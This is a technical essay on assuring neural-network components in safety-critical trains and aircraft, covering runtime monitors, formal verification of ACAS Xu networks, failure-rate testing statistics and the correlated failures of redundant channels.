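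When a rule fails, the monitor can switch from one learned network to another. The system has two, and one generally performs better but is sensitive to dirt in certain parts of the image. If dirt appears there, the monitor switches to the other. If neither network meets the requirements, the monitor switches to a conventional fallback. Another rule limits how often it may switch back and forth.

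The monitor's weak point is the data its rules use. The rule about the right edge relies on the network's own estimates of position and angle, so it never triggers if the network keeps estimating that the aircraft is on the centreline while it drifts off. Speed and starting position come from a navigation system, which helps, although He and Schumann don't treat its measurements as verified. They also don't report how many network errors the monitor catches or how often it raises false alarms. Many of the limits come from simulated runs, and Zheng and colleagues caution that a threshold calibrated on tests is not a formal guarantee.

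### How many alarms are real

Even a low false-alarm rate can be a serious problem for perception, because a camera produces so many images. Suppose a train's camera takes 10 images a second, or 36,000 an hour. If the monitor wrongly rejects 1% of the images that the network gets right, it produces about 360 false alarms an hour.

Suppose the network is wrong on one image in 10,000, and the monitor catches 95% of these errors. The network then makes 3.6 errors an hour, and the monitor catches 3.4 of them. With e for the network's error rate, c for the share of errors caught and a for the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

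ec / (ec + (1 − e)a)

which comes to 0.94%. More than 99 alarms in 100 are false, even though the monitor is right about 99% of the time. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500. A better network makes this worse, because it leaves fewer real errors among the same number of false alarms.

An error on one image usually does no harm, since the person on the track is still there a tenth of a second later. The monitor can wait to raise an alarm until it has rejected several images in a row. If false alarms on single images were independent, three in a row would occur with probability 0.01³, or one in a million, and the train would have a false alarm about once in 28 hours. Waiting for two more images takes 0.2 seconds, during which a train at 30 m/s travels 6 m. He and Schumann also tolerate short, infrequent violations of their rules to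 avoid too many false alarms.

But false alarms aren't independent, because successive images are almost identical. If a shadow triggers the monitor in one image, it will probably do so in the next. Suppose the false-alarm rate is still 1%, but each false alarm has a 90% chance of recurring in the next image. False alarms then come in runs of 10 images on average, with 36 runs an hour, and 81% of the runs last at least three images. If the monitor waits for three rejected images in a row, the train gets 29 false alarms an hour, roughly 800 times as many as the independent calculation predicts. To get back to one in 28 hours, the monitor would have to wait for 67 rejected images in a row. That takes almost 7 seconds, during which the train covers about 200 m.

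A better approach is to accumulate evidence over the whole journey and limit the probability of any false alarm during it. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor that does this. With a 1% limit, at most one in 100 three-minute taxi runs would have a false alarm on average, whereas a 1% false alarm rate per image would give about 18 false alarms per run. The method applies to learned certificates for control, where the monitor tests a stated mathematical condition. Perception would need a comparable condition that the monitor can test without knowing the right answer.

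### Assuring the monitor

If the monitor is a learned component, it needs assurance too. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) proposes a model that takes the same inputs as the network and predicts the risk posed by the network's output. An assessor who doubts the network because nobody can interpret its parameters has the same reason to doubt the monitor.

One reply is that the monitor can be much less reliable than the network. If the network is wrong on one image in 10,000 and the monitor misses 5% of those errors, only one image in 200,000 is both wrong and accepted. This reasoning is valid if the 5% was measured on that network's actual errors, which are scarce. Finding 100 of them takes about a million labelled images, and if the monitor catches 95 of the 100, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%. Guerin and colleagues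 add that a monitor's test results apply only to the network and operating conditions tested.

The monitor and the network may also fail on the same inputs, because they may share a dirty lens, a training set without wheelchairs, or features that don't distinguish an unfamiliar object from familiar ones. Giving the monitor a separate sensor removes some of these common causes, but a company that retrains the network still has to test the two together again.

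In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) used a driving simulator to show that further training of a neural network could make its safety monitor less effective. The network drove the car, and the separate monitor used a laser scanner to detect obstacles and apply the brakes. They tested the network at successive stages of training, first without the monitor and then with it. In some cases, further training made the network safer when it drove alone but made the car with both network and monitor less safe.

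Suppose, for example, that a network causes 100 dangerous situations per million kilometres. In 95 of them the obstacle is large and the monitor always brakes in time. In the other five the obstacle is too low for the scanner to detect, and an accident follows. After retraining, the network causes only 20 dangerous situations over the same distance, but eight involve low obstacles. Accidents therefore rise from five to eight even though dangerous situations fall by 80%, because the monitor now prevents accidents in only 60% of them, down from 95%.

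In a simplex architecture, the safety proof doesn't depend on the learned controller, but that advantage doesn't carry over to perception. The best response is to use conventional checks where they exist, such as operating limits, runway geometry and an independent sensor, and to treat a learned monitor as an addition whose benefit must be measured again after every retraining. Conventional checks mostly avoid the problem that a learned monitor needs assurance of its own, though the runway check still relies on uncertainties that the network estimates.

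### When there is nothing safe to do

An alarm is useful only if the system can do something safer than carry on. The simplex baseline may not help, because an old controller that relies on the network's perception of the track uses the same information as the new one. Stopping may also be dangerous. Terrosi and colleagues mention that a self-driving car that brakes hard can be hit from behind, but their experiment left out this risk, so false alarms caused no harm in it.

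Designers can avoid part of the problem by choosing the fallback before the monitor. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) starts with a limit on the perception error that the control system can tolerate. The fallback is planned around that limit, and the monitor predicts when the error will exceed it, which is more useful than deciding whether an image is unusual. This prediction still relies on an out-of-distribution detector, and the paper acknowledges that such detectors are generally heuristics without formal guarantees.

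The reaction can also be milder than an emergency stop. Suppose the train has a laser scanner that detects people up to 100 m away. With braking at 0.8 m/s² and a one-second delay, the train can stop within 100 m from about 43 km/h, so it can slow to that speed and continue when the monitor rejects the camera. This doesn't protect someone who is already on the track a few hundred metres ahead when the monitor rejects the camera. At 108 km/h the train needs almost 600 m to stop, so that person's safety depends on the network having detected them earlier.

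## Proving properties of the neural network itself

Even with backups and monitors, safety sometimes depends on the network's own answer. *Formal verification* tries to prove that the answer is right for a whole range of inputs, whereas a test checks only one. The engineer specifies a region of inputs, such as every pressure from 12.1 to 25 bar, and a property that the output must have, such as a score above zero. A program called a *verifier* then searches the region for an input that breaks the property. It finds such a *counterexample*, proves that none exists, or runs out of time.

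### Checking every case

The two-neuron pressure shutdown, which left the valve open at 21 bar despite full code coverage, is small enough to verify by hand. Its formula was

score = max(0, p − 12) − 2 × max(0, p − 16)

A neuron is "on" when it outputs a positive number and "off" when it outputs zero. Once we fix which neurons are on, the network's formula becomes linear.

| First neuron | Second neuron | Pressure (bar) | Score | Above zero? |
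|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Up to 12 | 0 | Outside the region |
| On | Off | 12 to 16 | p − 12 | Yes |
| On | On | Above 16 | 20 − p | Only below 20 bar |
| Off | On | Impossible | – | – |

With both neurons on, the score reaches zero at 20 bar, so every pressure from 20 to 25 bar is a counterexample. These counterexamples follow from the calculation, so nobody had to choose 21 bar as a test input to find them.

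Exact verifiers work through the cases in this way and discard impossible combinations as early as they can. But each extra neuron can double the number of cases, so the running time can grow exponentially with network size.

### Bounding the output

*Interval arithmetic* takes less computation. It calculates limits on the output by carrying the lowest and highest possible values through the network, without going through the cases. The corrected shutdown has a factor of 1 where the faulty one has 2. For pressures from 12.1 to 25 bar, its first neuron's output lies between 0.1 and 13, and its second's between 0 and 9. The score therefore lies between 0.1 − 9 = −8.9 and 13 − 0 = 13.

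This doesn't prove that the score stays above zero, although its true minimum is 0.1. The limit of −8.9 combines the first neuron's output at 12.1 bar with the second's at 25 bar, and the pressure can't be both at once. Dividing the range into smaller pieces reduces the error:

| Pressure (bar) | First neuron | Second neuron | Limits on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.1 to 16 | 0.1 to 4 | 0 | 0.1 to 4 |
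| 16 to 19 | 4 to 7 | 0 to 3 | 1 to 7 |
| 19 to 22 | 7 to 10 | 3 to 6 | 1 to 7 |
| 22 to 25 | 10 to 13 | 6 to 9 | 1 to 7 |

All the lower limits are now above zero, which proves the property for the whole range. Four pieces are enough for one input, but halving the range of each of a million pixel values would produce 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ pieces.

*Linear relaxation* keeps track of how each neuron depends on the input. In this range the first neuron's output is exactly p − 12. The second neuron's output bends at 16 bar, but it never rises above a straight line that starts at 0 at 12.1 bar and has a slope of 0.70. Therefore

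score ≥ (p − 12) − 0.70 × (p − 12.1)

The right-hand side is 0.1 at 12.1 bar and rises to about 4 at 25 bar, so a single calculation proves the property. When such bounds are too loose, verifiers split the region, or fix a neuron as on or off, and recalculate the bounds, a method called *branch and bound*.

### Compressing the ACAS Xu tables

ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones, is the standard test case for these methods. It also resembles a retrofit, because its lookup tables came first and the neural networks were meant to compress them to fit into existing computers. The tables take up 2 GB even after being reduced. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, the latest flight management computers from GE Aerospace have only 512 MB of memory.

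*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) describes networks trained to approximate the tables. In simulation the networks performed as well as the tables, and they were small enough for existing avionics. The version used in most verification work has 45 networks, each with 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. Each network takes the distance to the other aircraft (the *intruder*), two angles and two speeds, and scores five pieces of advice: carry on, turn weakly left or right, or turn strongly left or right.

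*Reluplex* (2017) introduced an exact verifier and applied it to these networks. Researchers wrote ten properties for it to check, one of which requires the network to command a turn if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. The properties now serve as a benchmark of 186 checks, with four properties checked on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. The original run times ranged from seconds to days, and some checks never finished.

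Ten properties still leave most situations uncovered. Damour and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, used the tables themselves as the specification. Their method has four steps:

1. Divide the input space into boxes whose corners are neighbouring points in the table.
2. For each box, list the advice that the table gives at the corners.
3. Try to prove that the network gives no other advice anywhere in the box. A fast verifier based on linear bounds goes first, and exact verifiers take the boxes that it can't settle.
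4. Keep the original table entries for every box where the proof fails.

In flight, a conventional program checks whether the current situation lies in one of the stored boxes. The system uses the table if it does and the network if it doesn't. This resembles a simplex architecture, except that the engineers know in advance where the network can't be trusted. In about 87% of the boxes, the table allows only one piece of advice, so the network must match it. The other boxes lie on the border between different pieces of advice, and there the network may give any advice that the table gives at a corner of the box.

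Damour and colleagues tried this on 304,000 boxes, for aircraft at the same altitude and fixed speeds. The fast verifier took about 15 minutes and the exact ones took 48 to 63 hours, depending on the network. Letting the speeds vary would raise the number of boxes 121-fold, to 36.8 million, and the exact verifiers would take at least eight months at the same pace. Engineers could spread that work over many computers because each box is independent. Damour and colleagues argue that the speeds they chose are usually the worst case.

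Their figure for the stored boxes is about 4 kB. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* gives 39 to 162 kB for the same work. It also gives 122 to 218 MB for the networks, far more than the 3 MB usually quoted for the 45 original networks. These figures differ widely, but all are well below the 4 GB needed to install the full tables.

The proof is also only part of the case for approval. Damour and colleagues' safety case for the complete system has 120 elements, including simulator tests that compare the hybrid with the tables. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* later used ACAS Xu to try out reusable argument patterns for the planned aviation standard on machine learning.

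*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* replaces the proofs with a check of every grid point. Its networks reproduce two simplified open-source systems from *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019). The check covers about 36 million points for the vertical system alone. In the best designs, the networks gave the right advice on at least 97% of the points, and a small table stored the correct advice for the rest. The total size fell by a factor of almost 1,000 for the horizontal system and more than 10 for the vertical one.

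Brute-force testing of every grid point works for any type of network, but it guarantees the network's behavior only at those points, and a real aircraft's state is nearly always between them. Engineers can extend the guarantee to these states by rounding each input to the nearest grid point before it reaches the network. The system then behaves like a large table, but rounding introduces small errors.

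### Near collisions in the ACAS Xu prototype

Even a complete set of proofs about the network's individual outputs doesn't show that two aircraft will stay apart. The advice changes every second as they move, and a series of individually reasonable turns can still bring them too close together. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that the neural network version of ACAS Xu lacked a proof that no collision could happen, whatever the starting positions.

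*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) examines whether aircraft following the networks' advice could nearly collide. The search starts from every possible near collision, defined as less than 500 feet of horizontal distance with no vertical separation. It works backwards one second at a time, keeping only the earlier states in which the networks would have given the advice that led to the later ones. If it reaches a state where the aircraft are still out of range of each other, the near collision could occur. To keep the number of states finite, Bak and Tran rounded positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks.

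Bak and Tran made assumptions that favoured the system. They assumed that the sensors were perfect, the drone turned at once and the intruder flew straight at a constant speed. Their search still found near collisions, usually in less than a minute, and these also occurred when they replayed them without rounding. In one, a faster aircraft approached from behind and the drone was already moving out of its path, but the networks turned the drone back into that path.

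Bak and Tran then limited the drone's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. They proved that the version with rounding has no near collisions in this range. The proof involved 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes on a large server. Just below the range, at 964 feet per second, they found another near collision in the original networks.

Random simulation would have had trouble finding some of these cases. In 1.5 million simulated encounters at the same altitude, Bak and Tran found 17 near collisions on average. When the vertical separation changed during the encounter, they found about one in 21 million encounters.

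These results don't show whether the fault lies in the networks or the original tables. For an owner whose tables are already approved, the equivalence proof is arguably more useful, because the owner can keep most of the existing safety case. But an equivalent network would also reproduce any near collisions that the tables allow, so the owner still needs evidence about whole encounters.

### What verifiers can handle now

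Researchers compare verifiers every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report results for seven verifiers on 25 sets of problems, with at most six hours for each set. A few of the sets show the range:

| Task | Parameters per network | Property | Time limit per problem |
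|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences sent to chatbots | 4,000 | Same class throughout a region that contains rewordings | 20 s |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Suitable advice over ranges of five inputs | 116 s |
| Classifying images with small transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same class if each pixel changes by up to 1/255 of its range | 100 s |
| Reading traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Same sign after small pixel changes | 480 s |
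| Classifying images into 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Same class after small pixel changes | 100 s |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 problems in the main part of the competition, 1,493 with proofs and 1,082 with counterexamples. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best verifiers now all use linear bounds with branch and bound, and run on graphics processors. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows how engineers can run the winner themselves from MATLAB, starting with its first 2026 release.

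Durand and colleagues' 2023 dismissal of formal verifiers as slow and limited to small, simple networks is now partly out of date, since the 2025 problems included transformers and a network with 138 million parameters. But parameter count is a poor guide to how much a proof covers. Some problems for that network involved changing a single pixel, and one set for indoor robots involved moving the camera by about a hundredth of a millimetre. Verifiers can cover wide input ranges when a network is small and has few inputs, as in ACAS Xu, but proofs for image networks mostly concern tiny changes.

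Verifiers also have bugs. NeuralSAT, which came second, gave five results in the main part that were wrong or lacked the required counterexample. An assessor would therefore want evidence about the verifier too. Kaulen and colleagues eventually want to require verifiers to produce proofs that separate programs could check.

### The proved model and the installed code

A verifier usually treats a network as a mathematical formula with exact numbers, but the installed network uses floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 comes to 1 if the computer subtracts first, but 0 if it adds first, because the format can't represent 100,000,001. A graphics processor or other accelerator may add up a neuron's inputs in a different order from the one assumed in the proof.

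This has already caused trouble in the competition, where some counterexamples broke a property on one type of hardware but not on another. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order and precision of the arithmetic and behave differently once installed. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

A developer is unlikely to produce such a network by accident. In the corrected shutdown the score never falls below 0.1, and ordinary rounding errors are thousands of times smaller. But a network on the border between "turn left" and "turn right" has no such margin, and a large network can amplify small errors from layer to layer. Developers can prove the property with a margin and show separately that rounding errors can't exceed it. If the inputs are rounded, they can instead run every case on the installed hardware, provided the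 hardware always does the arithmetic the same way. If a supplier shortens the parameters from 32 bits to 8 to save memory, the result is a different network and needs its own proof.

### Proofs for the switch and the monitor

The software around the network is conventional, so engineers can prove properties of it with older methods. For the train, they might prove that the switch never accepts a command that would leave less than the calculated stopping distance. For the hybrid ACAS Xu, they might prove that the system always uses the table inside a stored box. Such proofs have been rare because they required so much expert work. The proof of seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

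AI systems can now write machine-checkable proofs about ordinary software, which should reduce that cost. A conventional program checks each step of such a proof, so an assessor doesn't have to trust the AI that wrote it.

Many switches and monitors are much smaller than an operating system, and as proofs take less work, it becomes more attractive to put a simple, proven component between a network and the equipment it controls. The assessor still has to read the theorem carefully, because a valid proof is useless if it establishes the wrong property. A proof about the switch's code also can't show that the brakes will achieve 0.8 m/s² on wet rails.

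### Perception without a theorem to prove

For a network that detects people on the track, the useful theorem would be that it reports a person in every image that contains one. Proving this requires a mathematical description of those images, which nobody has. Developers usually prove *local robustness* instead, which means that the network's answer for one particular image stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount.

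A network can be locally robust without being correct. One that answered "clear track" to every image would be perfectly robust. The small transformers in the competition classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. A proof about the surroundings of one image also does not apply to other images. Durand and colleagues point out that pixel changes can represent sensor noise but not other errors, such as those caused by changes in brightness or scale.

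Engineers can bring the proof closer to the real task by putting a second network, an image generator, in front of the first. In a competition problem about an aircraft taxiing, the generator takes the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading and two numbers that represent variations in the surroundings, and produces the camera image. The verifier treats the generator and the controller as a single network with four inputs. Engineers can then state a property in terms of the aircraft's position, which is far more useful than one about pixels. But the proof covers only the images that the generator can produce. If it never produces the shadow that appears on the runway in the afternoon, developers have to rely on tests with real images for that case.

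## Estimating failure rates from tests

If the test images resemble those a network will process in service, the share it gets wrong is an estimate of its failure rate. Showing that this rate is low enough for a safety case is difficult because it takes so many tests.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a component fails at a rate of p per hour. The chance that it gets through t hours without failing is

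(1 − p)ᵗ ≈ e^(−pt)

To show that the rate is below p, developers have to test for so long that a component with rate p would probably have failed. For 95% confidence, the chance that such a component survives the whole test must be no more than 5%:

e^(−pt) ≤ 0.05, so t ≥ −ln(0.05) / p ≈ 3 / p

Showing with 95% confidence that a component's failure rate is below p per hour takes about 3/p failure-free hours of testing, or 3/p failure-free demands if the target is a rate per demand. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. If the component fails once during the test, the test has to last about 4.7/p hours to support the original claim at 95% confidence.

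| Target per hour | Failure-free hours | With one unit | With 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 years | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

Tests can show whether a component meets the targets at the top of the table. The No Entry sign detector described earlier, with its target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs per flight, would need 15,000 flights without a miss. Testing is not feasible for the target at the bottom, which requires 3 billion hours. The world had about 27,000 commercial jets in 2021, and if each flew 3,000 hours a year, the whole fleet would take 37 years to fly that many hours.

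Two papers from 1993 are the classic statements of this limit. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a program that may fail with probability 10⁻⁹ in a 10-hour flight. Even 10,000 copies running side by side would take 114 years on average to produce one failure. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reach a similar result for an observer with no prior knowledge of the program. After t hours without a failure, this observer should give even odds that the program will last another t hours, so even odds of surviving a billion hours requires a billion failure-free hours first.

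### What the rule assumes

The rule assumes that the tests are independent and drawn from the conditions of real use, that the system doesn't change, and that somebody notices every failure.

Successive images from a train's camera are so alike that the 36,000 it takes in an hour aren't 36,000 independent tests. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) count one image for every 1 to 10 metres that a car drives. On that basis, they estimate that showing directly that a car's perception is sufficiently safer than a human driver would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled images. Labelling them would cost at least €1.16 trillion, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019.

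Unrepresentative tests can mislead even when they last for years. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, imagine a program that can't handle 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020, then failed the next day. Under the zero-failure rule, those hours would have supported a failure rate below 10⁻⁴ per hour.

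Daniels and Tudor also object that most programs have memory, so the chance of failure changes from one run to the next. A program with a 16-bit counter might work 65,535 times and then fail when the counter overflows. They accept that a constant chance of failure might be a fair assumption for a simple interlock with no memory. A frozen network that judges each image separately has no memory either, so this objection applies less to it than to most software. The objection still applies to a tracker that follows objects from one image to the next.

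After a failure, developers usually want to fix the fault and keep the test hours they have accumulated. Fixing a network means retraining it, so strictly the count of test hours restarts from zero. Statistical models exist for programs that improve as developers remove faults, but the returns diminish because the faults that cause the most frequent failures show up first. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a command and control system, total testing time was 22 times the mean time to failure the program had reached after 40 failures, and 70 times the mean it had reached after 130.

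### Approval by process

Regulators approve airliner software based on its development process, not on a measured failure rate. DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting such rates, because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Littlewood and Strigini criticised the same position in an earlier edition of the standard, arguing that guidelines on good practice fall far short of the assurance needed. The target of 10⁻⁹ isn't excessive, because by their estimate it still leaves about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

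The record since then supports the process. According to Daniels and Tudor, in nearly 30 years no aircraft has been lost on a passenger flight because software developed under DO-178B or DO-178C failed to implement its requirements. Where software contributed to accidents, the requirements were wrong. When an Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993, one factor was a requirement that prevented the ground spoilers and thrust reversers from deploying until both main landing gear legs carried weight.

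This is a good reason to trust the process for hand-written software but a weak one for neural networks, because developers can't trace most of a network's parameters to requirements. With less evidence from the process, an assessor has more reason to ask for a measured failure rate.

### Reducing the number of tests

The most effective way to make testing practical is to give the network an easier target. If a function may fail at 10⁻⁹ per hour and an independent backup fails in one demand out of 10,000, the network only has to achieve 10⁻⁵ per hour, and testing 1,000 units can demonstrate this in under two weeks. Littlewood and Strigini report that British nuclear guidelines set 10⁻⁴ per demand as the lowest failure rate that can be assumed for safety-critical software, so designers who need a lower rate have to add separate protection.

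Developers can also count evidence from before the tests. In Bayesian statistics, an observer starts with a *prior*, a distribution describing their beliefs about the failure rate, and updates it with the test results. In the simplest version of Littlewood and Strigini's model, the prior works like b hours of earlier failure-free testing. After t real hours without a failure, the observer gives even odds that the program will run for another b + t hours without failing. If the safety case requires even odds at a million hours and the developers can test for only 1,000, then b has to be 999,000, so 99.9% of the total comes from what the observer believed before the tests.

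Such a strong belief is hard to justify. Suppose a company has used the same development method for ten products, all of which met their targets. An observer with no earlier opinion should give the next product an 11/12 probability of meeting its target, which leaves about an 8% chance that it will miss. Even this estimate is generous, because it assumes that somebody could tell that the first ten had met their targets. A Bayesian argument is still useful for more modest targets, and it puts the belief in writing, where an assessor can dispute it.

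Simulation can provide far more test hours than real operation, but it measures the failure rate in the simulated world. A thousand computers that each simulate operation at 1,000 times real speed would get through 3 billion hours in four months, and the simulator records where every obstacle is, so nobody has to label the images. But if the simulator leaves out a kind of glare that occurs in one hour out of 100,000, and the network always fails in that glare, the real failure rate is at least 10⁻⁵ per hour, however many hours the computers simulate. Butler and Finelli find that testing faster than real time can measure very low failure rates for systems that receive an input only rarely, such as once a month. They doubt that it helps real-time systems, which receive many inputs a second and whose answers often take longer to check than to produce.

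### Separate estimates for each situation

A single failure rate also hides differences between conditions. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, August 2026) proposes a method that divides the operational design domain into situations, such as "rain at night", and keeps a separate Bayesian estimate for each. The method is meant for data from service, including *shadow mode*, in which a network runs on real equipment without controlling anything. This suits the owner of a legacy system, who already has a fleet to run the new network on.

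If the network has r successes and s failures in a situation, and the prior is neutral, the estimated success rate is

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

When the system can't identify the situation with certainty, it divides the test result among the possible situations in proportion to their probabilities. If it estimates an 80% chance of fog and a 20% chance of clear weather, a failure adds 0.8 to the failure count for fog and 0.2 to the count for clear weather. The method then weights each situation's estimated failure rate by how often that situation occurs to get an overall failure rate.

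Herd and colleagues first simulated 5,000 operating cycles in eight situations with known failure rates, and the estimates converged on the correct values. They then trained the object detector YOLOv12 on BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 annotated driving images, and counted the people it found and missed in the 10,000 validation images. The ranges in the table follow from the same Bayesian model.

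| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated share found | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% | 65–66% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% | 64–66% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58% | 53–63% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% | 10–44% |

The overall figure looks precise but is almost no guide to how the detector performs in fog. Even 22 observations are enough to suggest that it performs much worse there, although several of those people may have appeared in the same image and so weren't independent tests. An owner could exclude fog from the operational design domain or collect more foggy images. If the trains or cars later moved to a foggier region, the owner could recalculate the overall rate without testing again.

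With very little data, the estimate mostly reflects the prior. The images contained one truck on a foggy night and the detector missed it, so the formula gives an estimated success rate of one in three. This is not evidence that the detector finds a third of such trucks, and Herd and colleagues sensibly treat it as a signal to test more. In the foggy dawn and dusk images, changing from a pessimistic prior to an optimistic one moved the estimate from 22% to 28%.

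CUBICS doesn't reduce the number of tests and may increase it, because each situation needs enough data of its own. Ten conditions with three values each would make 59,049 situations. The method gives no warning about situations that nobody listed, and it counts a missed person in the far distance the same as one directly ahead. It does help developers by showing where to test next. The miss rates in this experiment are far above any in the zero-failure table, with a third of all people missed even in clear daylight.

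### Two channels that miss the same obstacle

In theory, redundancy can greatly reduce such poor rates. If two channels each miss one obstacle in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same obstacle once in a million. Developers could then test each channel on a few thousand obstacles, enough to establish a rate of 10⁻³, and multiply the two rates.

Now suppose that 10% of the first channel's misses are also misses for the second. Both then miss about one obstacle in 10,000, which is 100 times worse. Gottschalk and colleagues give a general formula for two channels with the same small miss rate p, where ρ is the correlation between their errors:

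P(both miss) ≈ ρp + p²

With p = 0.001 and ρ = 0.1, the first term is 100 times the second. Improving the channels helps much less than it would if they were independent, because the result falls in proportion to p rather than p².

Two channels can fail together more often than independence would predict even if they share no parts. Suppose 1% of obstacles appear in fog, where each channel misses one in ten, and neither channel misses any in clear weather. Each channel's overall miss rate is then one in 1,000, so multiplying the two rates would predict that both miss one obstacle in a million. But even if their misses within the fog are independent, both miss 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one obstacle in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini give this as a reason why separately written programs fail together: when one fails, that suggests the input is difficult, and the other is then more likely to fail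 too. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found many more joint failures than independence would predict.

Gottschalk and colleagues looked for the same effect in pairs of small networks that classified handwritten letters or everyday objects. Pairs trained on the same images had error correlations of 0.71 to 0.74. Training on separate images reduced this to between 0.57 and 0.66, while using a different architecture made almost no difference. The networks were simple and misclassified 9% to 34% of images, so the figures may not carry over to a good obstacle detector. But at a correlation of 0.6, a second channel would remove only about 40% of the first one's misses. Giving the networks different views of an object reduced the correlation further, though not nearly enough to justify multiplying the two channels' failure rates.

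Testing directly for independence doesn't solve the problem. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving a sufficiently low correlation takes about as much data as testing the whole system. Butler and Finelli give an example in which each version fails at 10⁻⁵ per hour and joint failures occur at 10⁻⁷ per hour. A 100-year test would most likely show no joint failure. Engineers who took that as proof of independence would claim a failure rate of around 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is too low by a factor of several hundred.

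### A risk assessment for driverless freight trains

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, apply this kind of calculation to freight trains that run on ordinary open lines at up to 120 km/h with no staff on board. The hazard is that the system reports a clear track when there is an obstacle. They set the limit for this hazard at 10⁻⁷ per hour, which corresponds to SIL 3, arguing that a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision.

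The design has three modules with two channels each. In each module, one channel uses conventional image processing and the other uses a neural network. The two channels have separate cameras, processors and power supplies. A module reports an obstacle if either channel detects one. The train brakes unless all three modules report that the track is clear, so it fails to brake for an obstacle only if every channel misses it or another fault blocks the detection signal.

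One proposed method for estimating a network's classification error divides the images that the network recognises as obstacles into classes. Two images belong to the same class if one can change gradually into the other without the network changing its answer. Testers draw random obstacle images from a large database until they have seen every class. They then suppose that there is one more type of obstacle, which the network doesn't recognise and which appears at an assumed frequency, and calculate how much longer they would have to draw to find it. If the longer test doesn't find it, they conclude with a stated confidence that no such type exists at that frequency. For the conventional channel, the classes are the different paths through the program.

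Gleirscher and colleagues present this as an alternative to plain sampling, which needs a huge number of images to demonstrate very low error rates. If testers overlook a type of obstacle, however, the method can't do better than the zero-failure rule for that type. If the type makes up one obstacle in 1,000, a random sample needs about 3,000 images to have a 95% chance of including it, whatever the testers know about the other classes.

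The calculation doesn't use a measured error rate in any case. Gleirscher and colleagues assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles, after noting that published results suggest neither kind of channel yet gets below 2%. They also assume that obstacles or degraded images occur twice in 24 hours. The rest follows from a probabilistic model of the module, in which sensor and voter faults turn out to matter very little:

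1. Both channels of a module miss with probability 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016.
2. One module alone would have a hazard rate of 2/24 × 0.0016, or about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. (The paper prints 6 × 10⁻⁵, which doesn't match its own inputs, but either figure is far above the limit.)
3. All three modules miss with probability 0.0016³, which gives a hazard rate of 2/24 × 0.0016³ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

The result is almost 300 times better than SIL 3 requires, even though each channel misses one obstacle in 25. Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that such a system can already be certified for low-speed freight trains, even if it uses only cameras.

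That conclusion depends almost entirely on independence between the channels in a module and between the modules. For the channels, they propose using software to identify the pixels that led each channel to its answer, then testing statistically whether the two sets are related. They report no results from this test. It also seems to test the wrong thing, since two channels can use different parts of an image and still both miss a person in dark clothing at dusk. They recognise bad weather as a common cause of failure, but expect at least one channel to detect that its images are unusable and stop the train. That is plausible in dense fog but less so in light fog, when the images still look normal.

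Modest changes to the assumption are enough to break the limit:

| Assumption | Hazard rate per hour |
|---|---|
| All channels and modules independent | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Correlation of 0.6 between the channels in a module, modules independent | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Channels independent, 10% of a module's misses shared by all three modules | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 3 limit | 10⁻⁷ |

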